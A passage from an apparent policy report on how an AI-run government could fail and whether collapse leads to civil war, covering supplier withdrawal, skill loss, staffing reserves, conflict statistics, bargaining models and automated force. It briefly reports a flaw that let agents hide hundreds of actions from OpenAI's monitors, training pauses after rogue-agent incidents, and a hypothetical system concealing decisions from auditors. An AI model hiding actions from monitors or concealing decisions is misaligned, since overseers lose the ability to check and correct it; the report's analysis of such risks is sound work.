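OpenAI also held back a finished model that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". A delay is a milder problem than a withdrawal, but a tax office that had planned to use the new model that autumn would have had to keep an old one running.

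A government is much safer if it runs its own copy of the model on its own computers. The supplier could then refuse to update the system but couldn't turn it off, as it could if the government used a model hosted in a data centre abroad. Suppliers have strong reasons to keep a government as a customer and would usually give notice before ending service, but even six months' notice helps only if another system or enough people can do the work.

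### Switching off a system nobody trusts

Ministers might switch off an AI that is paying everyone on time if auditors found that it had been concealing some of its decisions. It may do harm that nobody can see if it is left running, but switching it off would stop the payments. The fewer people who can take over its work, the longer ministers are likely to keep using a system they distrust.

Restoring trust in a failed system may also take longer than repairing it. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the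 fixes. A cabinet could likewise have to decide whether to restart a national payroll system before anyone had verified the repairs, while millions of people waited for their wages.

The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill introduced in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. For a government that runs on AI, throttling could be the most useful of these, because the system might go on paying existing pensions while people checked its new decisions. But this ability would also let the company, or its home country, stop another country's government.

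### One model in every ministry

Agencies that run on the same AI model share its flaws, so one bad update could stop tax, pensions and policing on the same morning, along with the system that engineers use to diagnose faults. Other countries that had bought the model might be in trouble too. If each agency ran on separate software, a fault in one would leave the others working and able to lend staff.

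A large failure can also disable the tools needed to repair it. Engineers may be unable to restart a data centre because the identity system they use to log in depends on it. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when an outage of about six hours disabled many of the tools its engineers normally used to fix outages.

The clearest recent case of many agencies failing together was in South Korea, where they depended on the same building rather than the same AI model. On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down hundreds more to keep them from overheating. Officials first said 647 systems had stopped. They raised the figure to 709 almost two weeks later, after recovering the management system that held the full list.

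By then they had restored 193 systems, or 27%. They prioritized the services people used most, and the main portal for certificates was back within three days. The last systems returned at the end of December, about three months after the fire. About 125,000 officials also lost a total of 858 terabytes of working files from an online drive that had no outside copy.

South Korea kept functioning because its offices and staff were still there. Clerks accepted applications on paper, agencies extended deadlines, and people used plastic identity cards instead of the ones on their phones. People could still reach the emergency number by voice call. The government published its list of alternative services on Naver, a private web portal that the fire hadn't affected.

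In the Korean fire and the Costa Rican attacks, both countries lost records and ways of delivering services, but the officials who made the decisions were still there. A Korean clerk without a computer still knew who was entitled to a certificate. If the state had handed its decisions over to AI, the clerk might not have known the rule, so neither case shows what would happen to an AI-governed state after a similar failure.

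A spare copy of the software protects against some of these failures but not others:

| Cause | Would a spare copy help? |
|---|---|
| Technical fault | Yes, if it dates from before the fault |
| Attack | Only once engineers know that the intruder never reached it |
| Supplier withdrawal | Yes, if the government can run it without the supplier |
| Loss of trust | No, because people would distrust the copy as well |
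| Flaw in a shared model | No, unless it comes from a model without the flaw |

### Skills that fade and records nobody can read

If no copy of the AI is usable, people have to take over, and they may no longer know how. The evidence on skill loss is recent and comes from outside government. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% for colonoscopies done without AI. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

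In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI users averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The task took about an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens over a career.

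Some skills last better than others without practice. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation. Most could still fly by hand, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. If officials are like pilots, they will lose the ability to decide who should get a payment long before they forget how to fill in the form.

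Carvalho fears that such losses could compound throughout the workforce. His example is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that went from matching the median entrant in coding contests to beating 85% of entrants. A school student who reads about this has less reason to learn to code. The next group of students is therefore weaker, so the same program beats even more of them, and employers automate more of the work. He adds that people who skip the junior tasks in a profession struggle to supervise them later. People also learn less from colleagues who have lost skills, and the young have fewer examples to copy where few people work.

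Carvalho calls this a tail risk, and he has little evidence for the whole loop. He accepts that AI currently makes people more productive in several jobs. One of his precedents is the fall in literacy after the Western Roman Empire collapsed, but war and lost trade contributed a great deal to that fall.

A ministry could lose its skills without any collapse in the wider workforce. If 6% of the remaining officials leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 40% are still there after fifteen years. Even with that many people, the ministry might struggle to restart a payroll, because they would have spent years monitoring the AI on a screen instead of doing the work, and the officials who designed the old procedures were probably among the first to retire.

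Records can also become unusable. A pension file might show only that the system multiplied a payment by 0.83. A clerk can read the number but can't tell whether it reflects a divorce, a debt or a mistake, and without the model she can't work out next month's figure. Storage formats also become obsolete. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, with a new survey on laser discs. Within about fifteen years hardly any machine could play them, though scholars could still read the original book.

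Even skilled people with good records may lack the authority to act. A clerk who sends out millions in payments without legal authority could end up in court, so many clerks would sensibly wait for parliament to authorize them.

### When nobody knows the cause

A government needs to know why a system failed before it can choose a response. For example, the power might fail across a capital city on the night of a disputed election count. If a software fault caused it, the government should send engineers. If a foreign state did it, the army may need to prepare for further attacks, and if one of the parties did it, the police should investigate. A government that guesses wrong might retaliate against an innocent neighbour or arrest its opponents over a software fault. Each party would also have a motive to blame the other before there was any evidence.

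Investigators can seldom explain a major failure overnight. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, and people immediately wondered whether it was a cyberattack. Most of them had power again by the next morning, but the Spanish government took seven weeks to publish its explanation. It had found no sign of an attack and concluded that voltage on the grid had not been properly controlled. Spain wasn't holding an election at the time, and seven weeks of rumours did little harm. An AI that nobody fully understood could take longer to investigate, and people might not believe a diagnosis from the AI itself or the company that sold it.

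### An illustration with ten days of supplies

The numbers in this example are invented. A country's homes, shops and pharmacies hold 10 days of essential supplies when the AI that directs deliveries permanently stops working. Trained staff could restore distribution by hand in 6 days, but untrained staff would need 25. The last column assumes that rationing halves consumption from the first day, so supplies last 20 days.

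| Staff | When they start | Deliveries resume | Without rationing | With rationing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | At once | Day 6 | 4 days to spare | 14 days to spare |
| Trained | After 5 days of trying to restart the AI | Day 11 | 1 day short | 9 days to spare |
| Untrained | At once | Day 25 | 15 days short | 5 days short |
| Untrained | After 5 days of trying to restart the AI | Day 30 | 20 days short | 10 days short |

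Training makes the largest difference, but its benefit can be lost if the government waits too long to give up on the AI. Without rationing, the country with trained staff has to do so by the end of day 4, when engineers will probably still be promising to fix it within days. The country with untrained staff could last until day 25 only if everyone cut consumption to 40% of normal from the start.

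Real shortages would be less uniform. Deliveries would resume gradually, neighbours might send lorries, and farmers would sell food at the roadside. But even if stocks average ten days, a hospital may have only three days of insulin. Even in the worst row, the result is hunger rather than war, because war also requires armed groups with a reason to fight.

### Keeping people who can take over

Manual drills are the most direct remedy. Once a year, a ministry could switch off the AI for one province and have people pay that province's pensions for a week. This would keep staff in practice and show the government whether its real figure was 6 days or 25. The drill has to use real cases. If staff know the date and the AI has already prepared the files, they will only practise copying numbers. Drills will also cause some late payments, so ministers will be tempted to put them off.

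A second supplier protects well against bankruptcy or a price dispute, but less well against a flaw that both suppliers' systems share. If each system is down 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together for about three and a half hours a year. If half of each system's downtime has a common cause, both are down together for more than three and a half days a year.

AI suppliers have a lot in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. Rival systems also run on the same ordinary software. While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many web services use (The Straits Times). Suppliers may even choose to stop at the same time.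 Fortune (2026) described training pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic after a run of incidents with rogue agents. A government that used one company as a backup for the other could have found that both had paused training in the same month.

Carvalho recommends that democracies outside the United States build their own AI systems. Doing so would protect them from a foreign company's decisions, but a national model can still have faults, and a small country might end up with a worse model. Keeping government records safe is cheaper than building a model. Estonia stores copies of its most important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control. An AI-governed state could do the same, provided each copy included the rules and reasons in a form people could read.

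A staged handover would limit how much could fail at once. The government would automate one service, keep its staff for a full year, and then have them take the service back within a fixed number of days. It would automate the next service only if they succeeded. But staff would pass this test most easily in the first year, when they still remember the old job, so the government would have to repeat it long after the handover seemed finished.

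Paying people to stand by could use up the savings that justified the AI, depending on how many are needed to run a crude service without it. If a department's 10,000 officials cost £500 million a year and an AI does their work for £100 million, the AI saves £400 million. Keeping 1,000 of the officials would use up £50 million of that, and keeping 8,000 would use up all of it.

A crude service probably needs far fewer people than the original one. Costa Rica's repeated payroll was unfair to many teachers, but it took little staff time and got money to most public employees. A simple program that does the same sums every month could pay most pensions from a few ordinary computers, if people knew how to use it and had last month's list. The payments would become less accurate as people died, moved or lost their jobs, so the government could rely on this method for months rather than years.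 Services that depend on judgement, such as child protection, would need many more people from the first day.

The political objection is harder to answer than the financial one. In most years voters would not see the reserve do anything, and a finance minister who cut it would get the savings at once, while a successor would probably have to deal with the outage. After the cold war Sweden ran down most of its emergency stockpiles because they seemed a waste of money in peacetime, and it is now paying to rebuild them. Finland was also tempted to cut its stockpiles but kept them, including months of grain. A minister can show voters a full warehouse, but a reserve of officials looks much the same on paper whether or not its members could still run a payroll. A government that wanted to keep a skilled reserve would therefore have to publish the results of its drills.

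## Why some collapses of government lead to civil war

Most failures of government do not lead to war. Costa Rica lost its tax platforms for two months in 2022 without any fighting. But after Iraq's government fell in April 2003, the country descended into a civil war that killed nearly 30,000 civilians in 2006 alone. Researchers have tried to explain the difference using cross-country statistics, theories about how frightened groups behave, and case studies. Almost all of their evidence comes from states run by people using paper records, and most of the wars were in poor countries, so it applies to an AI-governed state only by analogy.

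### How often civil wars begin

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin counted 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They included a conflict if it killed at least 1,000 people in total, averaged at least 100 deaths a year and killed at least 100 people on each side. Their sample covered 6,610 country-years (one country observed for one year), so a civil war began in 1.92% of them. At that rate, an average country would have a new civil war about once every 52 years.

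The number of wars under way is much higher than the number that start in a year. In the period that Fearon and Laitin studied, about 2.3 civil wars began each year and only 1.85 ended, so the number under way grew. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, which leaves 57 between a government and an armed group. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, found that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries. Many of them are years old, and Uppsala's threshold of 25 deaths is far below Fearon and Laitin's, so dividing 57 by the number of countries would not give the annual risk of a new civil war.

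### Weak states and small rebel armies

Fearon and Laitin argue that grievances are too common to explain civil wars, which are rare. Most civil wars since 1945 have been insurgencies, in which small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases. Just 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas may be able to keep a destructive war going for years. A band that small loses quickly if the government knows who its members are and where they are hiding, so the risk of civil war depends heavily on whether the state has competent police and officials in the countryside.

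Fearon and Laitin found that among countries with similar incomes, ethnic diversity, democracy, and discrimination against minority languages and religions made no clear difference to the risk of civil war. The table gives their estimates of the chance that a civil war begins within ten years in an otherwise typical country.

| Feature | Lower-risk country | Higher-risk country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in 1985 dollars | 1% at $9,505 | 18% at $573 |
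| Population | 6.4% at 1.4 million | 16.4% at 56.3 million |
| Mountains | 6.5% with none | 13.2% if they cover about half the country |
| Oil | 10% if not a major exporter | 21% if fuel makes up over a third of exports |

The odds of a civil war were also 5.25 times higher in a state's first two years of independence, and 67% higher if its political system had changed sharply in the previous three years.

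National averages can hide the grievances that matter most. A fuel cut that affected only the north would barely change a measure of discrimination for the whole imaginary republic. In a 2010 study of ethnic groups rather than countries, Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found that groups shut out of central government were more likely to rebel. Grievance may therefore help to explain who rebels, even if it does not predict well which countries have wars.

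Fearon and Laitin think income matters mainly because rich states can afford good police, soldiers and officials. This makes their results hard to apply to an AI-governed state, which could be rich and suddenly have no working administration. Their sample is of little help, since the richest fifth of countries had almost no civil wars, and only two of the 114 wars outside the colonial empires began in the West.

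Their estimates allow a rough calculation, although they didn't design them for this. A country at the top income level in the table has about a 0.1% risk of civil war a year. Suppose losing its administration makes it as vulnerable as a newly independent state, which multiplies its odds by 5.25. It then has about a 1% chance of civil war in the next two years. But if income protects a country only by paying for its administration, the country should count as one of the poorest until the administration is working again. The same calculation then gives a chance of about 18%.

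The truth is probably somewhere between the two, because a rich country doesn't lose its roads, barracks or trained officers when the software stops. Its army may be as strong as before for the first few weeks, and how long that lasts depends on whether anyone can pay the soldiers.

### Money and recruits

The Oxford economists Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, compared grievance and opportunity as explanations for civil wars between 1960 and 1999. Inequality, a lack of political rights, and ethnic and religious divisions explained little, while economic conditions explained considerably more. On their account, a rebellion needs money and recruits before it can start. It can raise money by taxing exports of raw materials or collecting from emigrants, and it can recruit more easily where young men have little schooling and few jobs to give up.

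The statistics do not clearly separate the two explanations. A poor country may have more rebels because recruits are cheap to hire or because people are angry about being poor, and Collier and Hoeffler accept that economic measures could reflect some grievances. Fearon and Laitin found no effect from exports of raw materials, and they could not distinguish any effect of schooling from that of income. They also point out that an earlier version of Collier and Hoeffler's study had to drop about 34 of its 79 wars because of missing data, which mostly affected poor countries at war. Collier (2009) acknowledges that global data sets have severe limitations and should complement research within particular countries.

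If opportunity matters most, a rich state would be fairly safe at the start of an outage. Its young people have savings and careers to lose, and a soldier who expects his back pay next month has a good reason to stay in barracks. The danger would grow as people stopped expecting their wages to return. Rebels would need few recruits, since 2,000 fighters in a republic of nine million is one person in 4,500. They would also need money, which a militia holding the fuel depots could raise by selling fuel.

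### Divided elites

Fearon and Laitin emphasise what a state can do, but Goldstone, Bates and colleagues argued in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) that divisions among political elites matter more. In their view, a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency, so rebels win or survive only where elites are fighting each other.

They tested this by trying to forecast instability two years ahead. They matched each of 117 outbreaks between 1955 and 2003 with three countries from the same region that stayed stable at the time. Four facts about each country were enough to classify just over 80% of each group correctly: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

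The regimes most prone to civil war were partial democracies with factionalism, where elections are competitive but flawed and rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their odds of civil war were 28.5 times those of full autocracies, although the margin of error runs from about 7 to 118 times. Full democracies did not differ significantly from full autocracies.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that researchers consider low-level political violence when they code factionalism, so the model may partly use violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. This is a good reply, though deciding which countries are factional still requires some judgement.

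Because outbreaks of civil war are rare, the model raises many false alarms. Goldstone and colleagues tested it on the years 1995 to 2004, using only data from before each forecast. It placed 18 of the 21 outbreaks in the fifth of cases with the highest estimated risk, but 233 other cases in that fifth stayed stable, so about 7% of its warnings were correct. The model was also less accurate in other periods. It could help a foreign ministry decide which countries to watch, but it would be a poor basis for predicting a war in any one of them.

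In Goldstone and colleagues' data, instability began in 1.9% of country-years, almost exactly Fearon and Laitin's figure for civil wars. The match is a coincidence, because Goldstone and colleagues also counted events such as coups against democracies. Of their 141 episodes, 44 were sudden regime changes without a civil war or mass killing.

Their model can't forecast what happens after an AI government collapses, because the collapse of central authority is one of the outcomes it predicts. It is more useful for the years before and after. A rich AI-governed state would have low infant mortality and perhaps peaceful neighbours. A researcher who read its constitution might classify it as a full democracy, but one who asked whether voters could replace whoever made the decisions might classify it as a partial autocracy. Partial autocracies had about seven times the odds of civil war that full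 autocracies had.

The return to human government could be the most dangerous stage. If parliament voted to bring back officials, politics might split between Jedlička's "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". If each side expected to lose everything when the other won, the country would start to look like a partial democracy with factionalism.

A long democratic past might make a collapse less violent. *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* notes that episodes of instability in long-standing democracies tend to be shorter and less violent. An AI-governed state that used to be a democracy might keep some of this advantage. But after thirty years of AI government, few of its politicians would have ever negotiated a budget.

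### When nobody is in charge

A group may take up arms simply because it is afraid. Posen (1993), a political scientist at MIT, took an idea that scholars had long used to explain relations between countries and applied it to collapsing states. A threatened country has no world police force to call, so it has to protect itself. When a state's central authority disappears, the groups inside it are in the same position, which Posen describes as "emerging anarchy".

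The result is a security dilemma, in which each group arms to defend itself and so makes the others less safe. In the imaginary republic, the northern governor's militia could use its rifles and lorries to guard the fuel depots or to cut off the capital, and the army officers in the capital cannot tell which he intends. They send troops north as a precaution. The governor sees this as the start of an attack, so he recruits more men. The two sides could end up fighting even though neither wanted a war.

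The dilemma is worse when attacking first brings a large advantage, or when groups remember earlier violence. In Yugoslavia, Serbs and Croats had killed one another in the Second World War, and many Serbs lived in isolated areas of Croatia that would have been hard to defend. A rich country with no recent civil war and few weapons in private hands should be safer. But an AI-governed state that collapsed might lose its military records as well as its police. If the systems that failed had also kept the army's inventories and tracked its vehicles, neither side could check a rumour about where the other's troops were.

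Fear is a less convincing explanation for civil war when the state itself is the main threat. In Somalia, Siad Barre's regime bombed the city of Hargeisa in 1988 and did not fall until 1991, so the war began before the government collapsed. Leaders can also stir up fear deliberately, as Slobodan Milošević did among Serbs. A group's motive matters to mediators because a group that only wants to be safe has good reason to let observers into its weapons depots, while one that is planning an attack will probably refuse.

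### Why both sides may reject a better deal

Two sides that understand each other perfectly can still fight if they face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one side could break it later. Suppose the northern militia is strong now because the republic's soldiers have not been paid, and will be much weaker once the payroll is working again. The government promises to treat the north generously, but the militia has reason to doubt that the government will keep that promise after its army recovers.

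A simple model with two periods shows when the militia will fight. In each period the two sides are competing for a prize worth 1, such as a year's state revenue. If the militia fights today, it wins with probability p, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. War costs the militia c. Fighting today is therefore worth

2p − c.

If the militia waits, the most the government can offer today is the whole of the first prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the government will offer only enough to prevent a war. The militia's chance of winning will have fallen to q, and only one prize will be left, so it will have to accept q − c. The best deal it can trust is worth

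1 + q − c.

The militia fights if 2p − c is greater than 1 + q − c, which simplifies to

2p − 1 > q.

This is equivalent to p − q > 1 − p. The militia fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than its present chance of losing.

The table uses q = 0.3 and sets the cost of war at 0.2.

| Chance of winning today (p) | 2p − 1 | Value of fighting | Best deal it can trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
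| 0.8 | 0.6, above q | 1.4 | 1.1 | Fight |
| 0.6 | 0.2, below q | 1.0 | 1.1 | Accept the deal |

If the war at p = 0.8 also lowers the government's payoff by 0.2, the government can expect a total of 0.2 over the two periods. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave the militia 1.5 and the government 0.5. But the militia would have to receive at least 0.5 of its share tomorrow, when the government would need to offer only 0.1. The militia expects this, so it fights today, while it is strong.

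In this model, the shift in power is the only cause of the fighting. If p and q were equal, the militia would fight only if p were greater than 1, which is impossible. The cost of war, c, doesn't affect the militia's choice because it reduces the value of fighting today and what the militia can demand tomorrow by the same amount. This holds only while c is less than q. Above that, the militia's threat to fight tomorrow is not credible, and the deal is worth only 1. With p = 0.8, the militia would then accept the deal only if war cost more than 0.6.

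The model makes several other strong assumptions. Both sides know p, q and c, they care only about their expected gains, and they value tomorrow as much as today. They can divide the prize in any proportion, and a war settles the matter for good. Power shifts whatever they do, the government can make a final offer tomorrow, and no outsider will enforce a deal. Real groups often overestimate their chances of winning, which can start a war even when power isn't shifting.

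James Fearon used similar reasoning in 1998 to explain why the Serb minority in Croatia fought in 1991. The Yugoslav army was willing to help them then, but a Croatian state with its own army could later have broken any promise to protect them. This problem could be severe in the imaginary republic, where restarting the AI systems would shift power immediately.

### Four governments that stopped working

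Many Albanians had put their savings into pyramid schemes, which paid earlier investors with the money of later ones. The schemes collapsed in early 1997 with debts equal to almost half of the country's annual output. People blamed the government of President Sali Berisha, who later took Diella to the Constitutional Court. Police and soldiers in the south deserted, and crowds took more than half a million weapons from the army's depots. About 2,000 people died, many of them in robberies, feuds and accidents.

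On 9 March the main parties agreed to form a government of national reconciliation under Bashkim Fino, an opposition politician, and to hold an early election. An Italian-led force of about 7,000 troops began to arrive in April, and the opposition won the election in June. Goldstone and colleagues classify the episode as complex, meaning it combined more than one kind of instability. But the gangs and town committees in the south never became organised armies fighting for control of the state, so the episode falls just short of this report's definition of civil war.

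After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, looters stripped most of the ministries in Baghdad. In May the occupation authority banned senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs, which removed tens of thousands of officials, teachers and other professionals. A week later it dissolved the armed forces, putting nearly 400,000 soldiers out of work. Many arms depots were unguarded, and some former officers joined the insurgency.

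Most of the soldiers had already gone home when the occupiers dissolved Iraq's army, as defenders of the decision point out. But the occupiers could have called them back and paid them, and they promised former soldiers regular payments only after weeks of protests. The invasion also gave many people a separate reason to fight, so the Iraqi case is not evidence that dissolving an army would start a war in a country that nobody had invaded.

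Communist hardliners failed to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, and the country had dissolved by the end of December. Three people died in Moscow during the coup attempt. Russia took over most of the central ministries and their staff, while the leaders of the republics agreed to keep their existing borders and to leave the nuclear weapons under a single command. Two years later, Russian tanks shelled the parliament in Moscow and about 150 people died, but the fighting there ended within days.

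The periphery was much more violent. Goldstone and colleagues record the end of the Soviet Union as a change of regime without a war. But they list wars in Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Tajikistan, and one in Russia from 1994, when Russia invaded Chechnya. In several of these places, armed groups had obtained weapons from Soviet or Russian bases. Goldstone and colleagues list no war in the other ten successor states.

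After Belgium's election in June 2010, parties from the Dutch-speaking north and the French-speaking south took 541 days to form a government. The outgoing cabinet stayed on as a caretaker with limited powers. Officials kept paying pensions and collecting taxes, the regional governments ran the schools, and in March 2011 parliament backed the caretaker's decision to send fighter jets to Libya.

| Case | Officials | Arms | Army | Who governed next | Violence |
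|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Many fled in the south; most ministries in the capital survived | Crowds looted the depots | Much of it deserted | Parties agreed on a joint government within weeks of losing the south | About 2,000 deaths, mostly within a few months |
| Iraq | The occupiers dismissed tens of thousands | Looters emptied many depots | The occupiers dissolved it | The occupiers appointed a council in July; the first election came in 2005 | A long insurgency and civil war |
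| Soviet Union | Most stayed in their jobs under new flags | Mostly secure at the centre, less so on the periphery | Most units obeyed Russia or another new state | The republics' leaders, who agreed on borders | Little at the centre, several wars on the periphery |
| Belgium | All stayed | Secure | Under normal command | The old cabinet, until a new one was ready | None |

### What separated the violent cases from the peaceful ones

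Violence was worst where soldiers and officials lost their jobs, weapons were easy to take, and nobody had agreed on who would govern. The lack of a normal government mattered much less. Belgium's experience offers little reassurance about an AI-governed state, because Belgium could still pay its police while it had no new cabinet. The imaginary republic had almost the opposite problem, since it had a parliament but no payroll.

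Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. They also differ in wealth, and Fearon and Laitin's model would have predicted peace in Belgium from its income alone. The Soviet republics make a better comparison, because they all lost the same central government at the same time. In Kazakhstan the Communist leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, became president and kept most of the old administration. The country stayed peaceful even though more than a third of its people were ethnic Russians. In Georgia part of the new National Guard turned against the elected president and had driven him out of the capital by January 1992. Georgia also had disputes over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, so the split in its forces was not the only cause of its wars.

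A working administration doesn't fully protect a country from civil war either. Goldstone and colleagues list the United Kingdom as having an ethnic war from 1971 to 1982, because of the conflict in Northern Ireland. The British state paid its soldiers and pensioners throughout, and paid unemployment benefit to many of its opponents. These payments probably helped to limit the fighting, but didn't prevent it.

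Albania and Iraq suggest that what happens after a collapse can matter as much as the collapse itself. In both countries the army disintegrated and civilians armed themselves. Albania's parties quickly agreed on a joint government and held an election within four months, while Iraqis waited 21 months for theirs. This gave armed Albanians a date on which they could remove President Berisha peacefully. But Albania also had no foreign occupation and much less religious conflict, so the agreement doesn't fully explain why it fared better.

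### How an interim authority could help

An interim authority could reduce each of these dangers if the main groups agreed on it quickly. Speed matters partly because unpaid soldiers look for other work, some of it with militias, and partly because weapons are much easier to guard than to recover. After years of collections, Albania had recovered less than half of the weapons that people took in 1997.

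The authority would first need to pay people. It could repeat the last correct payroll, as Costa Rica did, and keep every soldier and official on it regardless of their politics. A purge might be justified later, but in the first months it would give trained people a reason to fight. The authority could ease the security dilemma by having both sides guard the fuel depots and arsenals together, with observers who could report where each side's troops were.

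It could also make a deal easier to trust. In the two-period example with p = 0.8, the militia expects 1.4 from fighting. If a neighbouring country could guarantee it at least 0.4 of tomorrow's prize, the deal would be worth as much to it as fighting. The guarantee might be a fixed share of revenue, and the neighbour would need troops or money to back it up. Alternatively, the authority could slow the shift in power by ensuring that neither side could restart the AI systems alone. If that kept q at 0.6 or above, the militia would have no reason to fight.

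Libya shows that a quick agreement may not be enough to prevent civil war. Its rebels set up a National Transitional Council early in the 2011 uprising, and the council handed power to an elected congress in August 2012. But the militias kept their weapons and commanders, even while the state paid many of their members. A second civil war began in 2014. Leaving both sides armed makes a deal easier to accept at first, because neither has to trust the other, but it preserves the security dilemma. An interim authority would probably have to pay the militias at the start and then merge or disband them in stages, with outsiders checking that both sides moved at the same pace.

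People might also refuse to obey an authority they had no part in choosing. Iraq's Governing Council included Shia, Sunni and Kurdish politicians, but the occupiers had picked them, and many Iraqis regarded them as American appointees. But consulting every region takes time that a country with unpaid soldiers may not have.

An AI-governed state could avoid much of this trade-off by choosing the interim authority in advance. Parliament could pass a law naming a caretaker cabinet with members from every region and allowing it to pay wages and pensions, but not to change the constitution. The cabinet's powers could expire after 90 days unless parliament renewed them. A caretaker could still refuse to leave, so the law would need to prevent any one member from commanding the army. In June 2010, everyone in Belgium already knew that the outgoing ministers would stay, so nobody had to negotiate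 over who would run the country. The imaginary republic had to begin those negotiations after its soldiers had gone seven weeks without pay.

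## What automated force would change

Automated force means police, surveillance or military systems that can act with few or no human operators. A missed payroll helped push the imaginary republic into war, but systems such as armed drones don't need wages. A government with enough of them might have no reason to fear a mutiny or a northern militia. The scenario's fourth claim would then be false, because nobody could form an armed group strong enough to fight.

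### A government that nobody can defy

Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways this restrains a government. Soldiers and police may overthrow a ruler who mistreats them or the communities they come from, or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units.

In Petrograd in 1917, troops shot dozens of protesters on a Sunday. The next morning one regiment mutinied, much of the garrison followed, and by Thursday the tsar had abdicated. Refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army jailed him, and his troops went in without him.

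Automation would weaken both restraints. *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that AI will make surveillance so extensive that a government might foresee unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the state. Such a system would probably flag far more harmless people than real threats, as in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example. But the state might tolerate the false alarms if it could automatically block travel and payments for everyone flagged, and the resentment of the people flagged would matter less if the government needed nothing from them.

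Automation would also mean fewer defectors. In Syria in 2011, some soldiers who refused to fire on protesters deserted with their weapons and helped to found the Free Syrian Army. Their refusal probably saved lives at first, but their desertion also gave the rebellion trained fighters for a war that lasted more than thirteen years. The opponents of an automated army would have to find weapons and training elsewhere.

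On this view, the danger is lasting oppression rather than civil war. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical country with little crime or petty corruption and efficient public services, where people still vote but can't change much and can't protest effectively. Even the worst governments of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. The paper warns that AI could remove this limit.

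The change might also be too slow to provoke a fight. Soldiers whom machines are about to replace have a reason to rebel while they still have weapons. In the two-period model from the previous section, a faction fights if 2p − 1 > q, where p is its chance of winning now and q is its chance later. Suppose an army has a 0.8 chance of overthrowing the government this year. If the government will replace most of the army by next year and cut that chance to 0.1, the army fights, because 0.6 is greater than 0.1. If the government replaces only a few units and next year's chance is still 0.7, the army has no reason to fight yet. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power may lead to war. A government could automate its army over twenty years without ever giving the soldiers a good moment to rebel.

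The objection is weaker while machines still need people. The US Air Force once estimated that it took at least 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air around the clock. Smaller and more autonomous drones would need fewer, but someone would still have to repair them and keep the power on. A strike by a few hundred technicians might ground them all. But it is much easier for a government to keep a few hundred technicians happy than 50,000 soldiers.

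### When the controls are up for grabs

Automated force protects a government only while that government controls it. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes this condition when it says that AI systems would not challenge authority or build up power of their own "if successfully controlled". In the breakdown scenario, the people in charge lose that control through a fault, an attack or a split among themselves.

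A human army usually weakens gradually after a government collapses, because many soldiers go on obeying officers they know. An automated one could stop within a minute if the system that authorises its orders failed. It could also stay at full strength under the control of whoever had the right credentials. A government with overwhelming force could therefore become defenceless without any fighting, and a rival who restarted the system could gain that force just as quickly.

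This would make the commitment problem worse. Suppose that the northern militia could do well against the officers in the capital today, but expects them to restart the system next month. If the restart only lets the capital pay its soldiers, the militia's later chance of winning might be 0.3, as in the earlier example. By the rule 2p − 1 > q, it fights if its present chance is above 0.65. If the restart also gives the capital an automated force, the later chance might fall to 0.05. The militia then fights if its present chance is above 0.60. (The rule alone would give 0.525, but the cost of war, which is still 0.2, now exceeds q and sets the limit instead.)

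That is a small difference. The model has only two periods, however, and its winner keeps the prize for just one period after the fighting. Somebody who gained an automated army might hold power for much longer. If the winner keeps the prize for n later periods, fighting today is worth

p(1 + n) − c,

where c is the cost of war. Waiting is worth at most

1 + qn − c,

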